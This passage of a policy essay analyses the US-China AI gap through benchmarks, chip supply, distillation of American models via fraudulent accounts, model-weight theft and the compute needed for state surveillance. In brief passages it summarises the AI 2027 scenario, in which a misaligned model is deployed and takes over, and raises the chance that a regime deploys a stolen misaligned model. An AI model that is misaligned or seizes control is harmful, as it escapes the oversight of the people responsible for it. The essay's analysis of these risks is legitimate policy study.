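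An eight-month gap between the best American and Chinese models can appear as only a few percentage points on some tests, because both now solve nearly all the easier tasks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. On difficult hacking challenges, DeepSeek scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI combines such results into one scale, on which GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, meaning its odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high.

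| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves a task | Implied chance for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 87.5% | 11.5 |
| 90% | 39% | 51 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |

An average score therefore depends heavily on how many easy tasks the benchmark contains.

The measured gap also depends on who chooses the benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that outsiders could not train for. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found, across 17 benchmarks, that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

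A model can also lead in one field and trail badly in another. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the leading American models in a test of building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached only step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The hacking result probably matters more to a state's military and intelligence services.

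Most estimates of the gap in months measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind on an index weighted towards everyday coding and agent tasks, but four to five months behind on an index that adjusts for difficulty. scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until March 2027, a gap of 11 months. This forward estimate is less certain but more relevant to what the leader could do before its rival caught up.

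The gap may now be widening. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who say that Z.AI (Zhipu) missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to data centres abroad. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) says the gap could reach nine months.

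These delays fit Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips and other American sources. A measured gap of six months does not show how far behind China would be without those sources.

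### Who has the compute?

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, and Nvidia's are also far more powerful. Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia first shipped in 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million.

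An earlier, widely repeated estimate of 4% comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025). McGuire deliberately assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, far more than most analysts expected. With a middle estimate of one million, the share was below 3%. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much as the United States as a whole.

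China's share of usable compute is larger than its share of production, because Chinese companies also own American chips and rent others abroad. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the US has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China. Anthropic cites a study that projects the US would have about 11 times as much if it tightened its controls. That is within the estimated current range, so tighter controls might do more to preserve the American advantage than to increase it.

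Export policy could change the ratio faster than Huawei can. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, calculated that rules introduced in January could allow sales of up to a million Nvidia H200 chips to China, about four times what China could make itself this year. This implies domestic production of roughly 250,000 comparable chips, far below Epoch AI's 880,000, probably in part because Epoch AI includes chips that Huawei makes with stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in most leading AI chips, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Few of the licensed H200s seem to have reached China, however.

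The spending gap is also very large. Four American companies plan to invest $650 billion this year, while Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Efficiency can make up for some of this gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, though Zhipu's models were only months behind.

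The Gulf monarchies can buy chips that China cannot. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 advanced chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. However, a data centre adds to the Emirati government's capability only if that government can decide who uses it. American companies are partners in the campus, and Washington can refuse to license replacements for ageing chips.

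Western sanctions prevent Russia from legally buying the best chips. The bank Sber and the internet company Yandex train their own models, mainly for Russian speakers. Another bank, T-Bank, adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen for its 2025 model. Russia may therefore get closer to the frontier mainly when Chinese developers publish better models.

### Who gains power inside the state?

Chinese AI capability is spread across many companies. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier but names more than a dozen Chinese developers with competitive models. One is the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. This distribution fits the government's economic policy. Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the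 economy rather than aim for artificial general intelligence.

Having many developers makes it harder for the head of one company to seize power through exclusive access to the best AI. It constrains the ruler much less, because he can give orders to all of them. He might even be safer with several developers, because he could have one inspect another's systems for secret loyalties.

The security services probably gain more political power from a given model than citizens do. They have camera footage, phone records and police files for it to search, and they can arrest people based on what it finds. Their internal models also seem to be exempt from the content rules that restrict public chatbots. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles.

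Citizens can still benefit a great deal from AI. It may give them better medical advice, cheaper education and higher incomes, and they can use it to get around some kinds of censorship. But they could lose political influence even as they become better off, especially if the state no longer needed their labour or taxes.

A shortage of chips may strengthen an authoritarian ruler at home. If compute is scarce, officials decide which companies and ministries get it, and the security services are likely to be among the first. If chips were plentiful, companies and citizens could get more of them without the government's help. Export controls could therefore weaken China relative to other states while making AI capability more concentrated within the country.

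The security services might not share the ruler's interests, though. If the head of the secret police controlled the best AI surveillance agents, he could use them to watch the ruler's allies, or the ruler himself. A ruler would have to keep some AI capability outside the security services to monitor them.

### When would a lead become decisive?

A lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if its holder can turn it into enough power to dominate every rival before any of them catches up. The same lead in months can matter more as progress speeds up. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months ahead can handle tasks four times as long. If automating AI research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 256 times as long.

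AI's ability to complete longer tasks does not automatically give a state military power. Hacking is probably the quickest way to turn that ability into power, because it requires no new factories. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. The United States has had that lead since April without coming close to dominating China. This is some evidence that such a lead does not quickly bring a decisive advantage, but Mythos Preview is far less capable than the systems people worry could provide one.

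New weapons and robots also have to be built, so a country with better factories might overcome a late start. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead in designing a weapon, and the leader and its rival need *B*₁ and *B*₂ months to build it in large numbers. The leader then has the weapon to itself for *L* + *B*₂ − *B*₁ months. If the lead is eight months, and building takes the leader 24 months and the rival 18, this is only two months. If the rival needed only 12 months, it would have the weapon first.

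This is a serious problem for an American lead, since China has the world's largest manufacturing industry. McGuire also considers China equal or superior to the United States in electricity generation and every other major input to AI except computing power. If China led instead, it would have plenty of factories but too few chips to run the AI that designed the weapons. AI might eventually automate the construction of factories, making existing industry less important, but existing industry would still have to build the first of them.

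Nuclear weapons are the other main reason for doubt. A state that attacked a nuclear-armed rival would need to destroy or disable almost all of the rival's weapons. If the rival had 200 launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be 13% (0.99^200). At 99.9% per launcher it would be 82%, which leaves nearly a one in five chance of a nuclear strike in return. These figures apply only if the launchers survive or fail independently. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable all of them at once, but the attacker could not be sure it had worked until it was too late.

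Nuclear deterrence does not prevent every kind of domination. A state whose economy grew ten times as fast as its rivals' could outgrow them without attacking them, and their nuclear weapons would be little help unless they were willing to start a war over it. It could also gain influence over their leaders or compromise the AI systems their governments relied on. But its rivals would see this growth for months or years, and they might threaten to attack data centres before they fell too far behind.

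A decisive advantage therefore seems to require either an extremely rapid acceleration of AI research or a long lead combined with strong industry and defences against nuclear weapons. A lead of less than a year in today's models meets none of these conditions by itself.

If one state became the sole leader, everyone else would depend on its restraint. If two states were roughly equal, each could resist the other, though they might race dangerously. Domination would be harder still if many states had advanced AI, because a potential conqueror would face a larger coalition. But good models alone would not give a state much influence in such a coalition. Qatar, for example, could download the same model weights as China and still be unable to run them on a comparable scale.

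### What would other autocracies get?

Authoritarian governments already import AI for surveillance, and China is the leading exporter. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao and two co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in imports of American AI, or in imports of other advanced technologies from China.

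The imports also coincided with declines in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that Chinese exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent more effectively. That is plausible, given the evidence that facial recognition reduced protest within China, but the trade data do not establish it. A government that has decided to crack down may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, and it might have weakened the courts without the cameras. Companies in democracies also sell tools of repression. Israel's NSO Group, for instance, sold its Pegasus phone spyware to several authoritarian governments.

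A city that buys a surveillance camera network usually needs its supplier for installation, repairs and updates, which may give the supplier's government some influence. A developer that publishes a model's weights gains no such influence over its users. Chinese open-weight models are already very popular abroad. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, over the 30 days to early October. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but the figure suggests that many developers are willing to use Chinese models.

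American policy has widened the difference. The Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, whereas any government can download Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that officials are also considering restricting Chinese open-weight models within the United States. Such a restriction would not stop people in Russia or Iran from using them.

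Dissidents and democracies can use the same weights and train away much of the Chinese censorship. But dissidents usually have far less compute than a government. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). At half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes and need ten of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips to hold them. Epoch AI estimates that each chip costs about $20,000, so ten would cost about $200,000. A ministry, a company or a well-funded exile group could afford that, but a dissident with a laptop would need a much smaller model or a foreign service.

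Publishing a dangerous model also creates a lasting risk of misuse, as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out. Defenders can use the best closed models to fix vulnerabilities before open-weight models become good enough to exploit them, but the time they have to do this is shrinking. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

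This supply of free models may not last. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping more of their best models closed. Other autocracies would then have to rely on older weights or ask Beijing for access, and Beijing could demand something in return. China might also lack the chips to serve these countries. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence of any large AI data centre abroad that a Chinese company both owned and operated.

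### Parity abroad and entrenchment at home

Parity between the United States and China could prevent either from dominating the other while allowing several regimes to entrench themselves at home. A regime needs much less AI to control its own population than to defeat a superpower. It can use models that are a year old, and it only has to outmatch citizens who have few chips and no army. An American lead of 12 or even 24 months might therefore stop China from dominating the world without doing much to weaken its Communist Party at home.

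A dominant state could in principle force entrenched regimes to give up some control, but nobody could force the dominant state to do anything. If it became authoritarian, no freer country would be left to undermine it by example, which is why Caplan fears world government. Several entrenched regimes in a divided world would be terrible for the people living under them, but each would still face outside pressure.

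If the aim is to avoid permanent lock-in, domination by one state is a more dangerous outcome than regimes entrenching themselves at home, though entrenchment at home seems considerably more likely. Entrenchment within several countries could last almost as long as domination by one if powerful regimes agreed to guarantee each other's survival, or if AI made borders so easy to defend that outside pressure no longer mattered. Either possibility weakens the case for accepting parity between states.

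## By what routes could an authoritarian state obtain a frontier model?

Any state can download a model that is several months behind the frontier, and China can also direct companies that train their own models. To get a leading American model, a state would probably have to steal the weights. Distillation and stolen methods are less direct routes, because they help only a developer that already has the staff and chips to train a model.

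A copied model goes out of date as other models improve. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete keeps doubling every four months, newer models will handle tasks eight times as long within a year. An old copy could still search police files as well as before, so its age matters mainly in competition with other states.

### Directing a domestic developer

Chinese law gives the state broad powers over AI companies. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), two laws from 2017, on national intelligence and cybersecurity, require all organisations to cooperate with the security services. A company ordered to hand over a model could not expect protection from the courts. Officials can also apply pressure informally. In 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares, days after its founder had criticised financial regulation in a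 speech.

A more specific rule, in force since 2021, requires companies in China to report software vulnerabilities (flaws that hackers can exploit) in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. If the rule also applied to flaws that a laboratory's AI found in other companies' software, the state could learn of them before anyone had fixed them. Ding accepts in ChinAI that this might happen with a model like Mythos. But he quotes a study that found the rule unclear about which companies it covers and how serious a flaw must be before they have to report it, and that raised doubts about whether the ministry could handle all the reports. The study also found that Chinese researchers were still contributing to vulnerability disclosures.

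Beijing seems to have used its powers lightly when companies release models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) says that Zhipu published GLM-5.2 and Moonshot published Kimi K3 without obvious close scrutiny, and that the government does not seem to check new models for hacking or biological capabilities. The White House, by contrast, responded to Mythos with what ChinaTalk calls a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Chinese developers talk to regulators regularly, so officials may have seen both models early, but the state gave up any exclusive use of them once the weights were public.

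The Chinese state might act differently if a Chinese model matched Mythos at hacking. Three ChinaTalk contributors put the chance that the state would keep such a model to itself at 10% to 20%. They thought a staged release, with ministries and trusted companies getting access first, was at least as likely as any other outcome. A fourth, Irene Zhang, put the chance of secrecy at 45%, citing China's history of secret strategic projects such as its nuclear weapons programme. These are personal guesses about a situation with no close precedent.

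A state that directs a developer can get a new model whenever the company trains one, so its capability need not go out of date. But it cannot order engineers to build something they do not know how to build, and heavy-handed control could slow them down. A secret project would also have to recruit from a small pool of researchers, many of whom have worked abroad and whom the security services might not trust.

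Foreign governments can do little about orders Beijing gives its own companies, except limit the chips those companies can use. Under the controls Washington tightened in November, data centres abroad need an American licence to supply Chinese AI companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that losing all access to overseas data centres could delay Moonshot's Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. Zhipu is less exposed because it has begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips.

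### Downloading open weights

An open-weight model is free to download, and sanctions cannot easily stop anyone from getting it. Even a state with good developers of its own may want one. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* says that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models.

A copy of an open model starts out behind the frontier and then falls further behind. If an open model trails the best closed one by eight months at release, and a ministry then takes a year to test and deploy it, the model will be about 20 months behind when it enters use. The ministry could switch to newer models more often, but it would have to repeat its retraining and security checks each time.

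A government could forbid its own developers to publish model weights. This would hurt the researchers and small companies that build on open models, and it would not affect existing copies or models from other countries. The Chinese government could also reduce the supply by restricting access to its country's models. ChinaTalk cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced ones.

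### Distillation through another company's service

CNAS describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train its own weaker one. The stronger model can write new training examples, produce step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, remove errors from existing data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem. The stronger model runs on its owner's computers, so the developer doesn't need to use its own chips for this work.

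In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Distillation can therefore keep a developer fairly up to date, as long as it can still access the latest models.

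DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden topics.

Larger campaigns came to light later in the year. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, Anthropic's figure for Alibaba was 151 million between May and July, according to a news report on radio station 93.5 The Lloyd's website. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's.

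In a memorandum of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to CNAS, the office promised to share information with American companies and hold the foreign entities accountable. In June, CNAS called for legal guidance to let companies exchange warnings without breaking antitrust or privacy law, and for sanctions on the middlemen who resell access. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation.

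### How much does Chinese progress depend on distillation?

In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the companies' distillation campaigns, which is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful but not that they could do little without it. The agencies also mistakenly say that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025.

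CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune its R1 model. A third of the extracted text would be about 8 to 21 times that amount, though CNAS says it would be larger "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, or roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens if they were of average length. That is less than it used to fine-tune R1, though DeepSeek may have run other campaigns that nobody detected.

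Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Toner said that it can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. She considers several other factors at least as important, including innovation by Chinese researchers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. Distillation can greatly improve an ability that a developer has no process of its own to train, but it is mostly used for fairly ordinary work such as refining existing data.

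A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would cost.

The next best evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that it had cut the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. At that rate, a distiller would need ten months to eight years to collect what it used to collect in one month. An unnamed Reuters source, cited in The Business Times, blamed the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 partly on such safeguards, which suggests that the loss matters. But Zhipu still released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model whose new design, Zhipu says, lets it perform as well as models about three or four times its size. New chip restrictions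 arrived at almost the same time as the safeguards, so their effects will be hard to separate.

One company's defences can also send distillers elsewhere. Constantin reports that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. If the alternatives are nearly as good, the gain from protecting one model is small.

These defences make the models less useful to some honest customers. Anthropic no longer lets users of its newest models edit earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's recorded reasoning, which some legitimate applications used to do. The three security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing why.

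### Stealing weights

A thief who copied a model's weights would get all of its abilities at once. Toner says the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, so stealing it would be difficult but possible. The most attractive targets may be unreleased models, especially those that companies use for AI research. The Cipher Brief warns that American officials might not know what such a model could do until after someone had stolen it.

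Thieves could get a model's weights without the records of how it behaved in testing, including any reason the developer had for holding it back. A regime might then unknowingly deploy a misaligned model that its developer considered unsafe. The model would also have the values its developer had trained into it, so the regime would have to retrain it before trusting it with anything political.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, set out five security levels (SL). Each describes the strongest kind of attack a laboratory could probably stop.

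| Level | Attackers that a laboratory could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Laboratories have good reason not to publish their weaknesses, so outsiders can only estimate how secure they are. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. This suggests a level of about SL3 at best. Security may have improved since, but SL5 would be very hard to reach for any company that serves millions of customers online. The Cipher Brief reported that some experts thought the commercial products then available could not defend internet-connected systems against states.

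Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expects China to succeed if powerful AI arrives soon. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he predicts security for three stages of AI:

- When AI makes research labour ten times as productive, security will be at SL3 or below, and a state that wants the model will be able to steal it easily.
- When AI outperforms the best human experts, security will have reached SL4 at most, and a state will probably steal the model.
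- When AI is far beyond human ability, security will probably be good enough to stop the theft, partly because AI will have helped to improve it.

He expects the United States to do the same if Chinese companies take the lead and keep their models closed. The two countries would then have similar models and differ mainly in compute.

Kokotajlo called theft "quite plausible" in a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. He said security staff at leading companies had told him the Chinese government had probably penetrated their systems already and could take what it really wanted. He also thinks the companies know of stronger security measures but choose not to use them, because these would slow research and let competitors get ahead.

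Both forecasts rest on informed judgment rather than a record of past thefts. One argument in their favour is that a state needs to succeed only once. If three laboratories each had a 10% chance of losing their best model in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft in three years would be 61%. The huge distillation campaigns, however, suggest that Chinese companies do not have the weights of the best American models, since they could otherwise query a copy in private. That evidence is weak, because they might lack the chips to run a copy at scale, or their government might have stolen a model and not shared it. AI could also change the balance between attackers and defenders, but Ding isn't convinced that it will help attackers more.

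Theft is a turning point in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In early 2026, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has reached only SL2. China steals its best model, Agent-2, in February 2027. The American government puts its own people on OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project, with little effect. OpenBrain has a much better model by March, but China uses the stolen one to speed up its own research and stays about two months behind. When OpenBrain later finds signs that a newer model is misaligned, that narrow gap becomes the main argument against slowing down. In one of the two endings, the company carries on and the AI takes over.

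In the scenario, the theft therefore does harm mainly by intensifying the race. Better security might prevent this, but it would also slow research. If a laboratory let very few people near its best model, safety researchers and outside testers would find it harder to study. Government help with security could also bring government control.

### Acquiring methods through recruitment and espionage

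A state can also try to learn how to build a frontier model. Toner says that the most important secrets about training methods are often only a few sentences long, and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads from one employer or country to another. A state could hire those researchers, which is usually legal, or spy on the companies they work for.

The thefts Toner lists had varied targets. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. Toner does not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor breach to a government.

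Stolen methods can stay useful for longer than stolen weights, because a developer can apply them to each new model it trains. They are much less useful to a state without chips or experienced engineers. Suppose an American company discovers a method that makes training twice as efficient, and a Chinese company with a tenth of its compute steals it. Both companies can now train models as if they had twice as many chips, so the tenfold gap in compute remains. Stealing methods can stop a state from falling further behind, but the state would need its own ideas or more chips to overtake the leader.

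Companies can limit each employee's access to secrets and vet new staff more carefully. But limiting access could slow research, since researchers make progress partly by discussing each other's work, and suspicion of Chinese-born scientists could drive some of them to take their knowledge to jobs in China. Secrecy can also hide dangers from the public, and Toner warns companies not to use protecting trade secrets as an excuse to withhold test results and other risk information, most of which would be of little use to a competitor.

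## Once it has a frontier model, what decides how close a state is to advanced deployment?

The number of chips a state can run the model on probably matters most, because money, time or the model's own work can make up for most other shortages. How much a shortage of chips matters depends on the task. A state with a tenth of its rival's chips may have more than enough to monitor its own people but far too few to win an arms race.

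### What a state needs besides the model

| Condition | When a state needs it | What can make up for a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for inference | Always | More efficient models, rented chips or slower work, each only in part |
| Chips and methods for training successors | To keep up with rivals | Downloading, distilling or stealing newer models |
| Skilled staff | Always, though in small numbers | Foreign contractors and, increasingly, AI |
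| Software that lets the model act | For anything beyond answering questions | Staff or AI can write it |
| Electricity | Always | Newer chips, which do more work with the same power |
| Institutions that can use the results | For most purposes | New agencies designed around AI, which take time to set up |
| Rulers' trust | For work that no person checks | Human checkers |
| Time | Always | More chips and AI labour, in part |

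A model by itself only produces output from text or images. To act, it needs software, often called a harness, that gives it files, carries out its commands and limits what it can access. A thief who took only the weights would have to write this software. In ChinAI, Ding describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. The engineers still had to direct the AI agents that wrote it. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and their main job became designing the agents' working environment and the feedback that guided them.

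That may change as models improve. Greenblatt argues in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that if several states have the same stolen model, the differences between them will come from compute, how long they take to adapt the model and how well they use it. He ranks compute highest because AI can speed up both adaptation and use.

Better engineering can help a state with few chips run more copies of its model on them. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) describes how Chinese developers use "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, and store the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. These techniques do less to close the gap with a rival, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods and American companies use similar ones.

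Electricity can partly compensate for poor chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more power and be harder to coordinate. China has plenty of cheap energy, so it can afford the extra power, but it lacks chips and would need three times as many.

A ruler's distrust of AI can leave compute unused. Suppose he wants a person to approve every report an AI agent writes, and each checker can read 20 reports a day. With 50,000 checkers, he could get a million reports approved a day. If each copy of the model wrote one report a day, a state with 11 million copies would get no more approved reports than a state with one million. A cautious ruler therefore loses less from a chip shortage than a trusting one, because he would not have used the extra copies.

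### Two states with the same model

Suppose states A and B start the year with the same model. A has enough chips to run 11 million copies at once. B has one-eleventh of A's compute, roughly China's position relative to the United States, so it can run 1 million. RAND compares such copies to "virtual employees", and on that view B has one-eleventh of A's workforce.

A's workers will also get better if A keeps training new models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year. If B left its copy unimproved for a year, A's newest model could therefore handle tasks about ten times as long (2^3.3) as B's copy could.

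B could not fully make up for this by running more copies. Ten agents that can each do a day's work can finish a ten-day project only if someone divides it into day-long tasks and notices when the pieces don't fit together. The older model may not be able to do that planning.

How much a tenfold gap matters depends on the task lengths involved. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models are now far beyond 30 minutes, so a tenfold gap between them should be substantial. But performance on real work may improve more slowly than test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that extrapolations from METR's measure give task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed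 in internal use, at an 80% success rate, and 41 times as long as Google's figure. If these ratios stayed constant, B would still fall tenfold behind in a year, but Naam finds that they are growing, which suggests that B's practical disadvantage would be smaller.

Falling prices help B. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an 11-fold fall takes ln 11 / ln 13 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. B could then do with its original chips what A could do at the start.

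| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at the start | 11 million | 1 million |
| Copies of the same standard after 11 months, if both states share in falling costs | about 120 million | about 11 million |
| Length of task the best model can do after a year, if only A improves its model | 10 times as long | unchanged |

Lower costs let B run as many copies as A did earlier, but the ratio of copies stays at 11 to 1 throughout because A's costs fall too.

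B also can't get these savings by keeping the same model. Much of the fall in price comes from newer, cheaper models that match an older one's score. OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. To benefit, B would have to train efficient new models or obtain someone else's. Open-weight releases currently make the second option fairly easy, but that depends on developers continuing to publish them.

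The 11-month figure is also an average. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. B would need about seven months to offset its shortage at the faster rate and 19 months at the slower one. Part of the early fall may come from companies cutting their profit margins, which would not help a state that runs its own copy. The estimate also comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). Police work might follow a different trend.

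### When is one-eleventh enough?

Access to a model matters most for tasks with a fixed threshold, beyond which a state gains little by doing more. Surveillance is the main example. In the earlier illustration, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of China's population would produce 14 million cases, which 280,000 human investigators could clear in a year if each case took a week. A copy of the model that worked at human speed without stopping would work about four times a person's weekly hours, so about 67,000 copies could do the same job. That is 7% of B's copies and 0.6% of A's, and A's other copies would add little once the cases were closed.

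The hardware is affordable too. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs ten of Huawei's newer chips to hold it. If each set of ten could run 50 agents at once, which is a guess, 67,000 agents would need about 13,400 chips, which would cost about $270 million at $20,000 each. Chan puts Huawei's expected output of one chip in the same series, the Ascend 950PR, at 750,000 this year, so the agents would need less than 2% of that number. Even if export controls halved China's supply, it would still have enough. The regime's opponents could raise the threshold by using AI to hide their communications, but they have far fewer chips than it does.

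A chip shortage does much more damage when the result depends on how a state compares with its rivals. Suppose A and B are both searching for the same flaws in widely used software, A runs 11 times as many copies of its model as B, and every copy is equally likely to find a given flaw first. B would find it first only one time in 12. If A's newer model also worked ten times as fast, B's share would fall to one in 111.

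Even this contest has a threshold, because a hacker may need only one good flaw to break into a system. With equal models, B would still find about eight flaws out of 100 before A did. B could do serious harm with those, even though it could not protect its own systems as well as A could. Compute is also only one of the things that decide military power. Nobody knows, for example, who would win a war between two states with the same AI if one had ten times the compute and the other had five times the drones, a question raised by a commenter on Greenblatt's post.

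### When AI does the research

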